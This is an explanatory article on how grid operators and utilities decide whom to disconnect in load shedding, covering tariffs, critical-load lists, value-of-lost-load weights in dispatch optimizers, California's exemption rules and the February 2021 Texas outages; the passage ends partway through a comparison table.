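# Who Loses Power First: Contracts, Critical-Load Lists and AI Grid Dispatch

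## How power is cut on purpose and how software chooses where

Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of some electricity customers to balance supply and demand on a power grid and keep the rest connected. Grid operators resort to it when generators cannot meet demand, or when a damaged or overloaded line cannot carry enough power into an area. Because there is no time in an emergency to debate who should lose power, utilities follow a priority order, which sets the sequence in which they cut customers or circuits and lists those they spare. Utilities, regulators and customers settle most of that order beforehand, in tariffs, lists of critical facilities and contracts. Software already carries out some of these cuts, and programs called dispatch optimizers can also choose which cuts to make.

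### Why supply and demand must match

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power plants and batteries must supply what customers draw at every moment. On an alternating-current grid, the large generators turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, which is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a training document from NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for North American grids, compares frequency to the water level in a tank, which drops when customers drain water faster than pumps add it. When customers draw more power than a grid's plants and batteries supply, the missing energy comes at first from the generators' rotation, so the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

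Grids lose generators daily, but most customers never notice because several responses stop the fall in frequency and then reverse it. Inertia, the energy stored in rotating machines, slows the fall in the first seconds. Governors, which NERC likens to a car's cruise control, sense the lower frequency and raise the output of their generators, while motors in factories and homes turn more slowly and draw a little less power. Together, these responses stop the fall within about a minute, but they do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. Control centers do that with software called automatic generation control, which reads the state of the system every few seconds and signals generators to produce more or less.

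If governors had no spare generation left to draw on, frequency would keep falling until demand shrank to match supply. NERC warns that the frequency at that point could be low enough to cause cascading outages or a complete collapse. Load shedding cuts demand in selected places before frequency falls that far.

### The usual sequence in a shortage

Grid operators try several other measures before they disconnect anyone involuntarily. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of that state, first starts more power plants, draws on its reserves and calls on customers who have agreed to reduce their use. If reserves keep falling, it declares an emergency. ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026) sets out three emergency levels. The figures are in megawatts (MW), and one megawatt serves about 250 Texas homes at peak hours.

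| Level | Trigger | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserves below 2,500 MW, no recovery expected within 30 minutes | Start any remaining plants; import up to 1,220 MW; call on up to 2,184 MW from plants that can serve more than one grid |
| 2 | Reserves below 2,000 MW, no recovery expected within 30 minutes, or frequency below 59.91 hertz for 15 minutes | Ask the public to conserve; cut up to 1,000 MW at large industrial customers who receive payment for it; use utilities' load management programs (70 to 300 MW); lower the voltage (1,200 to 1,300 MW) |
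| 3 | Reserves below 1,500 MW, or frequency below 59.8 hertz for any length of time | Order utilities to disconnect customers |

The frequency limit for the last level lies only a third of one percent below normal.

The second and third levels are separated by the line between non-firm and firm service. A utility plans to maintain firm service at all times and cuts it only in an emergency. It may curtail non-firm service under stated conditions before it cuts firm customers. A factory might choose non-firm service because an interruptible tariff, a rate that pays or discounts a customer for accepting cuts, makes its electricity cheaper. Entergy's *Understanding load shed*, a page for customers of a utility in the southern United States, calls such voluntary reductions "a last line of defense" before the company interrupts other homes and businesses. Even when they don't prevent load shedding,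 they lower the number of megawatts the utility must cut elsewhere.

Other operators arrange the early steps differently. MISO operates a grid that stretches from Manitoba to Louisiana, and its *Operating Procedures* (2022) puts demand programs, reserves, emergency purchases and public appeals into a single stage. Firm load shedding again comes after all of these.

But this sequence takes time. When a large power plant fails without warning, operators may have to skip every earlier step and disconnect customers immediately, according to *Load Shed*, a fact sheet from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. Households can therefore rely on interruptible factories being cut first only when a shortage builds slowly.

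When a grid operator orders firm load to be cut, it sets the amount and the utilities choose where to cut. According to ERCOT's *Using Load Shed to Address Shortages in the Generation Supply* (2024), each of the 20 companies that carry out its orders takes a share equal to its percentage of the previous year's peak demand. A company with a tenth of the peak must therefore cut 100 of every 1,000 megawatts. Each company decides how to do this, and ERCOT does not oversee the plans. MISO has more control over its members. If Entergy does not shed enough in time, MISO sheds the required amount on its behalf.

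When supply has recovered and the grid is stable, the operator tells the companies to reconnect everyone. Entergy notes that some circuits come back late because a crew has to close a breaker by hand.

### Cuts by order and cuts by relay

Utilities disconnect firm customers in two ways. In manual load shedding, a person gives the order, control-room staff open the breakers, and the utility usually rotates the outage among groups of customers. SMUD's *Rotating outages* describes a plan that divides the Sacramento area in California into 41 sections. Each section loses power for about an hour, and none has a second turn until all have had a first. In Texas, smaller companies aim for turns of 10 to 30 minutes, and larger companies aim for an hour or more.

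In manual load shedding, a person decides to cut power, but software may still run the schedule. The American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding* describes two city-owned utilities that use different amounts of automation. Austin Energy in Texas uses an automated system with manual inputs that steps through a preloaded list of circuits, while Lincoln Electric System in Nebraska does most of the work by hand.

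Automatic load shedding requires no decision during the emergency, because engineers have chosen the circuits and the trigger frequencies long before. An underfrequency relay disconnects a circuit within seconds or fractions of a second when the grid's frequency falls below a set value. Lincoln's relays drop 10% of the utility's load at each of three frequencies, so a deep enough fall would cut 30% of it before control-room operators could respond. These outages do not necessarily rotate. LP&L, the utility in Lubbock, Texas, tells customers that an automatic cut lasts until ERCOT has resolved the emergency.

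Both methods draw on the same circuits. BTU, which supplies Bryan, Texas, sorts its circuits into three classes. It reserves circuits that together carry at least 25% of its load for the relays, as ERCOT requires, sets aside others because they serve critical customers, and rotates outages among the rest. The relay circuits are normally left out of the rotation because a relay can relieve the grid only if its circuit is still drawing power when the frequency drops. A house on a relay circuit therefore has some protection in a slow shortage but is among the first to lose power in a sudden one.

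### Why cuts fall on feeders

All these plans cut power by feeder, a distribution circuit that serves many customers and is usually the smallest part of the network that a control room can switch off remotely. Southern California Edison (SCE) explains that one circuit can serve up to 2,000 customers and doesn't necessarily follow streets or neighborhood boundaries, so an outage can affect only one side of a street.

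A utility that protects a hospital therefore also protects whoever shares the hospital's feeder. The *ELS FAQ* from Austin Utilities in Austin, Minnesota, explains why some residents lost power when a friend did not. It says the utility did not select individual customers but tried to choose feeders where a cut would do the least harm, and that people on the same feeder as medical or emergency services may have kept power.

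Someone who depends on an oxygen machine at home loses power with the rest of the street if they are on an ordinary feeder. BTU lets such residents register as critical care customers and makes extra efforts to notify them, but it doesn't guarantee them power. SCE doesn't guarantee any customer uninterrupted service either, and it may have as little as 10 minutes between the declaration of an emergency and the first cuts, which is too little time to notify people individually.

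Protecting a feeder also shifts more of the cuts onto the others. Suppose a utility reserves a quarter of its load for relays and another quarter sits on critical circuits, leaving half for rotation. An order to cut 10% of total load then keeps one in five of the eligible customers dark at any time, and an order to cut 25% keeps half of them dark. At 50%, all of them are dark and the rotation stops. Three grid managers write in *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 3)*, published by MRO, the reliability organization for the upper Midwest and central Canada, that large, fast cuts combined with the protection of critical loads may leave no room to rotate. Texas reached that limit in February 2021.

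Geography can also override the list. If one line is overloaded, only cuts in the area it feeds will help, and the same customers may have to stay off until conditions improve. SCE's assurance that rotation affects no customer more than any other can therefore be true only for circuits in the rotation, and only when the shortage is system-wide.

### Who writes the order

A priority order has three main sources. The first is the tariff, a utility's published prices and terms. The utility drafts it, a regulator usually approves it, and the customer decides whether to take an interruptible rate.

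Critical-load designations are less formal. Regulators or legislators may define the categories, but the local utility keeps the list, and facilities often get on it by applying. BTU accepts applications from hospitals, police stations, water works and parts of the natural gas system, among others. Lincoln divides its list into two tiers by how serious a sustained loss of power would be, and its written policy calls each placement a "best judgment" estimate. Its categories include prisons, the State Capitol and airport runway lights. ERCOT takes no part in these decisions and does not know where the critical customers are. A listed facility is less likely to lose power, but LP&L warns that essential facilities may still lose it in both manual and automatic cuts.

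The third source is the connection agreement, the contract a customer signs with the utility or grid operator to join the grid. A regulator has generally approved its terms or can review them. The agreement matters most for very large customers such as data centers, because it can make some or all of their supply non-firm from the first day.

Different parties write these documents, which may conflict. For example, a gas compressor could be on both a critical list and an interruptible tariff. Ordinary households don't negotiate any of the three. They receive firm service by default, and their place in the outage order depends on which feeder serves them. SCE prints each customer's outage group on the bill.

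### Dispatch optimizers and the value of lost load

A dispatch optimizer is software that chooses generation levels and load cuts to minimize a stated cost, subject to constraints. Grid operators have long used such software to find the cheapest mix of power plants every few minutes. Engineers let it cut power to customers as well by adding those cuts to its options and putting a price on them.

The objective is the stated cost, which is the expense of running the plants plus a charge for every megawatt-hour (one megawatt for one hour) that customers want and do not get. This charge can differ between customer groups or circuits, and the different charges are called weights. Constraints are conditions that any solution must meet. Supply must equal demand at every point of the network, no line may carry more than its limit, and the hospital's circuit must stay on if the engineers include that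 condition. The program searches for the lowest-cost combination that meets all the constraints. If two cuts would relieve the shortage equally well, it chooses the one with the lower weight.

Austin Energy's system works through a list that people have loaded into it. An optimizer computes a new set of cuts for each situation, so the priority order exists only in its weights and constraints. A learned controller gets its cutting rule from training on simulated shortages. The weights shape that training and are harder to find afterwards.

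One candidate for the weights is the value of lost load, an estimate of the harm done by not supplying a customer, expressed in money per megawatt-hour. Economists mostly get it from surveys that ask customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, what compensation they would accept for one, or what one would cost them directly. *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), by the consulting firm Brattle, puts the value for a one-hour outage at $3,964 per megawatt-hour for households, $22,721 for medium and large businesses and $666,907 for small businesses. The small-business figure is so high partly because these businesses use little electricity, so the cost of a lost hour is divided by very few megawatt-hours. The system-wide average was $35,685, and ERCOT recommended $35,000.

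Texas commissioned the number to weigh the benefits of grid investment, not to decide whom to cut. But an optimizer that used the figures for each customer class as weights would cut households first. A slide deck by ERCOT (2024) summarizes Brattle's review of 11 studies from North America, Britain and Germany, which also typically found lower values for households than for commercial and industrial customers. What people say they would pay depends partly on what they can afford, so a low figure for a poor household may reflect its income as much as the harm it would suffer.

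Officials also have considerable influence over the value of lost load. In 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission allowed MISO to raise its figure from $3,500 to $10,000, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K* (2025). Brattle's work on Alberta averages the value over the customers an outage is likely to hit, which gives a lower figure if they are mainly households.

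In the Texas estimates, the value per megawatt-hour for households also falls as an outage gets longer, from $3,964 in a one-hour outage to $1,091 in a 16-hour one. By these figures, cutting 16 residential feeders of one megawatt each for an hour apiece would cost about $63,000, while cutting one of them for all 16 hours would cost about $17,000. An optimizer with these weights and no other instruction would therefore leave the same feeder dark all day, so anyone who wants the outages to rotate has to add that as a constraint.

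## California's public list of customers exempt from rotating outages

BTU in Texas and Lincoln in Nebraska each decide which customers go on their critical lists. In California, a state regulator has set the categories since 1976, holding public hearings first and publishing its reasons. These categories apply to the state's three large investor-owned utilities: Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in the north, and SCE and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) in the south.

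The California Public Utilities Commission traces the system to the 1973 oil embargo, which cut the supply of fuel to power plants. The next year the legislature ordered the commission to plan for shortages. Section 2771 of the California Public Utilities Code requires the commission to decide which customers and uses of electricity provide the greatest public benefit and serve the greatest public need, and to rank all others below them.

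### From ranking uses to listing customers

The commission first tried to rank uses of electricity. It heard 117 witnesses, most of whom wanted special treatment for their own product or service. A PG&E witness illustrated the difficulty with bread. Protecting a bakery would also protect its cookie production, and the bread would be of little use unless the delivery company and the store were protected too. In *Decision No. 86081* (1976), the commission concluded that the social value of particular products was too subjective to use for ranking, except where health, safety or security was at stake.

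It instead set five priorities based on what the electricity was used for. The first included operating rooms and home kidney machines, and the last included heated swimming pools and ornamental lighting. Air conditioning was to rank the same in a home, an office or a fire station. But a utility can open a breaker to cut power to a whole feeder, not just to the air conditioners on it, and in 1977 the commission's staff reported that utilities could not carry out the ranking.

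The commission's *Decision No. 91548* (1980) therefore separated the rules for mandatory curtailment from those for rotating outages. It kept a ranking by use for mandatory curtailment, in which customers reduce their own consumption. For rotating outages, which the utility controls, it listed the kinds of customers that utilities should normally spare. Someone on a kidney machine at home had top priority in mandatory curtailment but no exemption from rotating outages.

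The commission's own pages give two different numbers for this decision. The original is numbered 91548, and later orders from 1980, 1982 and 2001 use that number. An attachment to a March 2001 draft is headed *Decision No. 91584*, which transposes the last two digits. The same attachment reprints the 1980 list next to the one proposed for 2001. The table compares the 1980 list with the rules after further changes in 2001 and 2002.

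| Customers | 1980 | After the 2001 and 2002 rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Police, fire, prisons, national defense, telephones, air and sea traffic control, emergency broadcasters, the power system and its fuel supply | Exempt | Exempt |
| Hospitals | Exempt with 100 beds or more | All exempt, with skilled nursing facilities |
| Water and sewage utilities | On request in an emergency | On request in an emergency |
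| Areas served by networks (interlinked circuits that are hard to restart) | At the utility's discretion | At the utility's discretion |
| Rail rapid transit | Not listed | Exempt where the commission agrees |
| Customers connected at transmission voltage | Not listed, but generally left out of rotation | Exempt only if they supply the grid on balance or if cutting them would endanger it |
| Customers who promise to curtail | Exempt | Exempt |

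If there is time, large customers below this tier, with demand of 300 kilowatts or more, receive an individual warning, as do others who can show that an outage would cause major economic damage or danger. Everyone else hears about outages through the mass media.

PG&E and General Motors asked the commission to reconsider the 1980 decision. The commission refused in its *Order Modifying Decision No. 91548 and Denying Rehearing* (1980), which summed up its policy in three principles. The burden of cuts should be shared equitably, the first cuts should not directly affect economic production, and customers should reduce their use as much as possible early so that rotating outages might not be needed. The second principle matters mostly before rotation begins, because after that factories that are not on the list lose power in turn, as homes do.

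### Why 40% of demand must remain available

Every exemption leaves fewer customers to share the outages. In 1980 the commission told the utilities to plan to cut up to 50% of their load in one-hour rotations. In *Decision 82-06-021* (1982), it admitted that it had not based the 50% on any analysis and called the figure "our optimistic upper limit of expectation." SCE could rotate outages across 56% of its peak load, SDG&E across 45% and PG&E across only 37%.

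Part of that gap came from how the utilities compiled their lists. SCE's staff contacted each nonresidential customer and left out those whose backup generators could power them for an hour. PG&E selected customers by industry code and did not check for generators. The commission preferred SCE's approach and told the utilities to review their lists every year.

It also replaced the 50% target with 40%. If a shortage lasts more than an hour, the utility can reconnect one group only by disconnecting another of the same size, so it can cut no more than half of the available load at once. A 40% target therefore supports a cut of 20%. SCE testified that a sudden shortage larger than that would trigger automatic load shedding before operators could start rotating outages.

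The 40% figure became a minimum that no new exemption could breach. Water and sewage utilities are on so many circuits that exempting them all would have left too few in the rotation to meet that minimum. They must instead ask for power when they need it, for example to fight a fire, and the commission expects the electric utility to grant any reasonable request.

### How exemption spreads along a circuit

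Exempting a customer means exempting its whole feeder. In 1976 the circuits on SDG&E's proposed priority list carried 40% of the company's load, but the essential load on them made up only 5% of the company's total. The other customers on those circuits would also have been spared, which the commission called a "totally fortuitous free ride."

*Rotating Outage Programs*, a chapter of the commission's March 2001 draft, reports that about 2.0 million PG&E customers were on exempt circuits by 2001, although fewer than 1,700 were essential. The commission applied the same ratio to some 5,000 essential customers across the three utilities and estimated that more than 5.8 million others were exempt only because they shared a circuit with an essential customer. That estimate is probably too high, because SCE had about as many customers as PG&E in 1982 and exempted a smaller share of its load in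 2001, and SDG&E is much smaller. The true figure may have been nearer 4 million.

One remedy is to put essential customers on their own circuits, which PG&E said could cost between $500,000 and $1 million per circuit. The commission ordered studies anyway and allowed its staff to approve projects worth up to $5 million at each of the two larger utilities, PG&E and SCE, and up to $1 million at SDG&E. At PG&E's lower estimate, $5 million would pay for ten circuits. Where the essential customer is close to a substation, a cheaper method is to install a remotely controlled switch just past the customer, so the utility can cut power to only the rest of the circuit.

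In 2001 the commission also ended the utilities' practice of generally leaving customers on high-voltage transmission lines out of the rotation. Utilities had done this because there were few such customers in 1980. By 2001 many large customers took power this way, and the commission saw no reason to exempt them because of their voltage.

### Small hospitals and nursing facilities

SCE proposed the 100-bed threshold in 1976, and also an exemption for any hospital without enough backup generation for life support. The commission adopted only the threshold. In 2001 an association of 28 rural counties pointed out that 16 of them had no hospital with more than 100 beds. The commission agreed that patients in rural hospitals "can be just as sick or injured as their urban counterparts", and in April 2001 it exempted all hospitals, before it knew how much load this would remove from the rotation.

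The commission left skilled nursing facilities off the list because it had no figures on the effect. In May 2001 it created Category M, a temporary exemption for a limited number of other customers whose loss of power could threaten public health and safety. Nearly 10,000 customers applied within weeks. The commission granted the status to 405, including 88 nursing facilities, and let the exemption expire in September 2003 because it wanted businesses to prepare for outages themselves.

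The utilities had meanwhile supplied the missing figures. They appear in the commission's *Curtailment Priorities*, part of a 2002 decision.

| Share of load available to rotate | PG&E | SCE | SDG&E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only hospitals with 100 beds or more exempt | 51.0% | 55.4% | 54% |
| All hospitals exempt | 46.4% | 49.7% | 54% |
| Skilled nursing facilities exempt too | 40.6% | 46% | 49% |

All three utilities stayed above 40%, so the commission kept the small hospitals on the list and added every licensed skilled nursing facility. Many of the nursing facilities were already protected because they shared a circuit with another essential customer. Of the 303 SCE circuits that served one, about 240 were exempt for this reason, and the new rule removed only 63 more from the rotation.

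The change cut PG&E's available load from 51.0% to 40.6%, so the same shortage would leave each remaining customer without power for about a quarter longer on average. The commission called the new figure "precariously close" to the limit. The Office of Ratepayer Advocates, which represents consumers before the commission, objected that neighbors of a small hospital would escape outages for no good reason. It wanted small hospitals and nursing facilities to install their own generation or cut their peak demand by 20%. The commission refused because it required nothing similar of police or fire stations. PG&E added that rural circuits usually serve fewer people, so exempting a rural hospital tends to spare fewer neighbors than exempting an urban one.

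People who depended on medical equipment at home remained in the rotation. PG&E had about 22,000 life-support customers in 2001, and exempting every feeder that served one would probably have breached the 40% floor. The commission required the utilities to try to phone these customers when an outage was imminent. It did not require the utilities to inspect backup batteries, because the utilities lacked the expertise and could have been liable for a death.

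### Avoiding outages by promising to use less

A large customer can also stay connected by joining a voluntary program called Optional Binding Mandatory Curtailment. A customer who joins must reduce the load on its entire circuit by the same percentage that the utility is cutting from its system.

Suppose a university campus draws 10 megawatts and has a circuit to itself. If the utility cuts its load by 5%, the campus must come down to 9.5 megawatts until the emergency ends, but it can choose what to turn off. If 40% of the system is in the rotation, the same cut keeps one in eight of the ordinary circuits dark at any time, so their customers lose 12.5% of their electricity on average. The campus loses only 5% because it has to cut only the system-wide percentage, while customers in the rotation also make up for the exempt circuits.

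At first, participants had to show they could cut their load in half. The University of California argued that this made no sense once the utilities planned to cut no more than 20%. Its members would also have to hold their reductions throughout an emergency, while other customers lost power for an hour at a time. Nobody objected, and in *Decision 82-09-028* (1982) the commission lowered the requirement to 20%, in steps of 5%.

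Few customers could use the program. A company that shared its circuit had to make up its neighbors' share of the reduction or persuade them to join. Food processors called this requirement discriminatory. PG&E had five participants in 1982. SCE warned that it routinely moved customers between circuits and that a move could disqualify them. State law has since made participation easier for farms and water suppliers by letting them use backup generators to meet their promised reduction, under Section 740.9 of the Public Utilities Code.

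### The outages of August 2020

After 2001, California had no more rotating outages of this kind for nearly 20 years, according to the Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee's *Summer Readiness* (2021). They returned during a heat wave across the western United States. On the afternoon of Friday, 14 August, the grid operator, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), lost 475 megawatts of generation. At 5:15 p.m. it called for about 800 megawatts of reductions from customers who had agreed to make them. That was not enough, so at 6:36 p.m. it ordered the utilities to cut 500 megawatts, divided proportionally among them, and ten minutes later it ordered another 500, according to Phipps, in *Briefing on system operations*. The outages affected 491,600 homes and businesses for between 15 and 150 minutes, according to a California State Assembly white paper.

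The next evening, wind generation fell quickly as demand rose. The California Energy Commission's *Joint Response to Governor Newsom Letter* (2020) also cites an unexpected loss of other generation. CAISO ordered a cut of 500 megawatts at 6:28 p.m. It canceled the order 20 minutes later, when wind output rose by more than 500 megawatts, according to FERC's *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (2020). This time 321,000 customers lost power for 8 to 90 minutes.

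These cuts were far too small to test the 40% floor. The utilities' 2002 filings imply a combined load of about 46,000 megawatts, and 1,000 megawatts is roughly 2% of that. The totals also don't separate essential customers from others, so they don't show whether exempt customers kept their power.

The length of the outages was a clearer failure. By 2001 the commission was planning for outages of 60 to 90 minutes, but on 14 August 2020 some customers lost power for two and a half hours. The next day, some waited more than an hour for power to return after CAISO canceled the outage order. PG&E had raised concerns about reconnection as early as 1980, when it asked for two-hour outages because its crews had to travel to unstaffed substations. The commission insisted on one hour, largely to keep food from spoiling.

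Long outages also weaken the case for *Extreme Temperature*, another part of the 2002 decision, in which the commission declined to give homes priority in very hot or cold weather. Medical evidence indicated that outages of up to 90 minutes carried little risk and that heat usually harmed people after more than two days of exposure. An extra hour without air conditioning is still far short of two days, but the 2020 outages came during a heat wave that lasted several days, with little cooling overnight, so some people may already have been under strain when they lost power. Assemblymember Holden (2021), who chaired the utilities committee, said the public also had little or no warning of the outages.

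The state's energy agencies accepted responsibility for the shortage. One of its several causes was the planning standard. CAISO's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* explains that utilities and other suppliers had to contract for enough power to meet the peak of an average year plus 15%. But the heat wave brought temperatures 10 to 20 degrees above normal to areas where 32 million Californians live.

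### The rules in 2026

As of 2026, Section 2771 still requires the commission to rank customers and uses, and the categories have changed little since 2003. An undated notice to SCE's customers, *Essential Use Customer Classification and Priority System for Rotating Outages*, lists 13 categories. The main addition is Category N, which covers refineries and other parts of the critical fuel supply chain. In 1976 the commission wanted gasoline production to face cuts along with the rest of industry, and in 1982 it left refineries off the list despite Union Oil's request to add them.

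## Texas in February 2021: missing designations and outages that did not rotate

In February 2021, ERCOT ordered cuts of 20,000 megawatts in Texas, twenty times what California had cut the previous August, and took nearly three days to lift the last of them. Texas utilities had left most gas facilities off their critical-load lists, so the cuts also reduced the fuel supply to power plants. The utilities exempted circuits that served critical customers or carried underfrequency relays, which left too few circuits to rotate the outages among. Some homes went without power for as long as four days in freezing weather.

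### How the cuts reached 20,000 megawatts

*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a joint federal inquiry by FERC and NERC, reconstructs the event. Demand on the ERCOT grid reached a winter record of 69,871 MW at 8 p.m. on 14 February, and many power plants failed overnight. ERCOT declared an emergency at 12:15 a.m. and ordered its first 1,000 MW of firm load cuts at 1:20 a.m. It soon ordered another 1,000 MW, but plants kept failing and the frequency kept falling. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, the generators' protective relays could have disconnected about 17,000 MW of plants, which could have blacked out the entire ERCOT grid.

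By 7 p.m. on 15 February, ERCOT had ordered utilities to cut 20,000 MW of load. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, nearly half the record demand. ERCOT could import little more than 1,000 MW from other grids. MISO and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) faced the same cold but imported nearly 13,000 MW from farther east, and supply shortages forced them to cut load for only a few hours. ERCOT told utilities to reconnect the remaining disconnected load at 11:55 p.m. on 17 February.

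FERC and NERC report that more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) gives nearly the same figure for homes and businesses, which would mean that many more people lost power. At least 210 people died, most of them in connection with the outages. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse.

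Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the damage at $4.3 billion. They used a value of lost load of $6,733 per megawatt-hour for firms and $117.60 for households, so a lost megawatt-hour counts 57 times as much at a firm as in a home. FERC and NERC point out that such calculations cannot accurately value the lives lost.

### How cutting power reduced the gas supply

Frozen equipment caused 44.2% of the generator failures across Texas and the neighboring states, and problems with natural gas supply caused another 27.3%. Gas wells and processing plants rely partly on electricity to run their pumps, compressors and controls, so a utility that shuts off the feeder to a gas field can deprive a power plant of fuel.

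Utilities in Texas relied on gas companies to apply for critical status, and most of the production and processing facilities that the inquiry team surveyed did not have it. One reason may be that the application form from the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, excluded "field services", a category that usually covers gas producers. At least one producer had enrolled some of its sites in an ERCOT program for customers who agree to have their power cut in an emergency, so those sites were due to lose power before any firm customer.

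The cuts and the gas shortage then reinforced each other:

1. ERCOT ordered cuts, and utilities switched off feeders that served wells and processing plants.
2. Those sites slowed or stopped, so less gas entered the pipelines.
3. Gas-fired power plants ran short of fuel and reduced their output or shut down.
4. With less generation available, ERCOT had to keep the cuts in place or order more, which kept gas sites dark and put others at risk.

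ERCOT did not anticipate this because the utilities choose which circuits to cut off. The pipelines fared better. Only 10 of the 32 that supplied data had any sites with critical status, but all of them had backup generators or batteries at their major facilities.

The loop made the shortage worse but did not start it. Sixty percent of the gas-fired units with fuel supply problems had already failed or reduced output by 14 February, before any firm cuts. At its lowest, Texas gas production was 70.1% below the January average. Cold and icy conditions caused 58% of the decline in gas production across the whole region. Loss of electricity caused either 21.5% or 23.5% (FERC and NERC give both figures), including at sites that lost power because ice had brought down a line. Even if load shedding had caused all of those power losses, it would directly explain less than a quarter of the decline.

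The inquiry team could not determine how much of the power loss at gas sites came from deliberate cuts, because storm damage happened in the same hours and nobody had a full list of the gas sites on each feeder. Gas companies also keep their records by a "gas day" that runs from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m., so the figures for 14 February include more than seven hours of load shedding. Loss of electricity accounted for 18.1% of the production decline on that gas day and 21.6% on 17 February, the worst day, but because of this overlap the difference does not measure the effect of the cuts. Without a better number, nobody can calculate how many megawatts of generation were lost because of the load shedding.

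Federal investigators had warned Texas after an earlier freeze in February 2011. They named load shedding, frozen wells and icy roads as the three main causes of lost gas production, and recommended that utilities review which gas facilities should count as critical.

### Why the outages stopped rotating

On 15 and 16 February, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut load equal to between 14% and 28% of its peak. The utilities had to keep at least 25% of their load on relay circuits and also spare their critical circuits, but on those figures alone, many should still have had some circuits to rotate.

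NERC's *Managing Underfrequency Load Shed Obligations and Service to Critical Loads*, a paper from March 2022, explains part of the difference. As utilities switched off ordinary circuits, the relay circuits made up a growing share of the load still connected, as much as 60% at several companies. A company that had 25% of its load on relay circuits and cut 28% by hand would have reached only about 35%. The companies at 60% had therefore probably put much more load on relay circuits than the rules required, or had cut much more than the average. Utilities could have rotated outages between any surplus relay circuits and the neighborhoods already without power.

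The surplus also endangered the grid. If the relays had operated, they would have cut far more load than the engineers had planned, and the frequency could have risen too high.

Some companies ran out of ordinary circuits to cut and, with ERCOT's permission, cut relay circuits by hand. ERCOT's relays operate in three groups, each at a lower frequency than the last, and on several occasions ERCOT told companies to use the middle group. FERC and NERC recommend starting with the group set to the lowest frequency, because the grid is least likely to need it.

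San Antonio's utility sorts its circuits into the same three classes as BTU and had the same difficulty. A representative told Texas Public Radio (2021) that the challenge was to make more circuits available for load shedding so that outages would be shorter.

### Austin Energy's two-tier list

Austin Energy entered the storm with a critical list in two tiers, CL1 and CL2, with CL1 given higher priority for power. Thomas Pierpoint, then its vice president of engineering, told the American Public Power Association that the lists were "frequently and well-scrubbed." The software was supposed to rotate outages among noncritical circuits, giving each 15 minutes of power followed by 10 minutes without. That schedule would have left 40% of those circuits without power at any time.

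The orders soon exceeded what the utility had planned for. In 2011 it had cut 158 MW for six hours, but in 2021 it had to cut more than 700 MW for three days, according to the Austin Monitor. At about 2 a.m. on 15 February it switched off about 200,000 customers and told them they were part of a rolling blackout. Later that day its general manager, Jackie Sargent, said the same customers might not have power until Tuesday, the Austin Monitor reported.

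Once the software had used up its preloaded list, staff cut relay circuits by hand. They could not switch off the interlinked network that supplies downtown Austin without serious complications, so they asked businesses there to use less power, and many did. They also cut power to industrial customers that were especially sensitive to outages, but warned them first.

Skibell and Lee (2021), in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, obtained Austin Energy's figures for the morning of 16 February, which the utility calls the peak of the crisis. Across Austin, 43% of customers had no power. The figure was 8% in the downtown ZIP code and between 62% and 77% in two ZIP codes in neighboring East Austin, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents.

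Sargent said further rotation would have endangered hospitals and public safety facilities. That is a strong reason to protect hospitals, but not every facility on a critical list needs continuous power. NERC advises against giving all critical loads the same priority, because some can safely lose power for several hours. The policy in Lincoln, Nebraska, reserves the top tier for facilities where an outage of more than two hours could have serious consequences. If a lower-tier circuit can safely go without power for an hour, cutting it would let the utility restore heat for that hour to a neighborhood of similar size that has been dark since the day before. A second tier helps these neighborhoods only if the utility decides beforehand when to start cutting it.

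### Who lost power

A spokesman for the Public Utility Commission of Texas told E&E News that the state did not require utilities to report whose power they cut or why (*Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*, 2021). Researchers therefore looked for other evidence of the outages.

In *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, Shah, Carvallo and colleagues (2023) used nighttime satellite images of Texas to compare the brightness of each patch of ground, about 450 meters across, on the four storm nights with its brightness over the previous 13 months. They removed cloudy images, corrected for the glare of snow and counted a patch as dark if it was at least 1.6 standard deviations below its normal brightness. They chose that threshold because its results best matched the outage totals utilities had reported for each county. They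 then combined the patches into census block groups, which typically have fewer than 2,000 residents.

The method worked well in cities. Its estimates correlated at 0.94 with Austin Energy's counts by ZIP code, although in Houston it missed about a quarter of the areas where sensors recorded an outage. It was less reliable in thinly populated areas, and it cannot distinguish a deliberate cut from an outage caused by a fallen power line.

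Outages affected about 33% of the population in the areas with the largest minority share, against 18% to 19% in predominantly white areas. The simple averages barely differed by income, ranging from 22% to 24%. A regression then compared areas within the same county, allowing for snow, critical facilities and other factors. The odds of an outage rose by about 1% for each 1% increase in the minority share and by about 7.8% for each additional $10,000 of median household income. A fuller version of the model estimated the likelihood of an outage at 70% to 80% in the wealthiest areas with a high minority share and 30% to 35% in the wealthiest white areas, but ethnicity made little difference in low-income areas.

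Lee and colleagues studied only Harris County, which includes Houston, using location data from mobile phones. They took a fall in phone activity as a sign of an outage, since routers and phone masts lose power and batteries run down. They compared the lowest-income quarter of census tracts with the highest-income quarter, and did the same for the Black and Hispanic shares of the population. Low-income and minority tracts had significantly larger and longer outages. But phone activity also falls when people leave home, so the method may partly measure who went to stay elsewhere.

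Three other analyses used different measures. *The 2021 Texas Power Crisis* (Flores, McBrien and colleagues, 2022) compared counties. *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (2022) looked at how long census tracts took to recover, and Skibell and Lee compared outage rates with income across Austin's ZIP codes.

| Study | Minority areas | Low-income areas |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, Texas | More outages | Little difference on average |
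| Lee and colleagues, Harris County | Larger and longer outages | Larger and longer outages |
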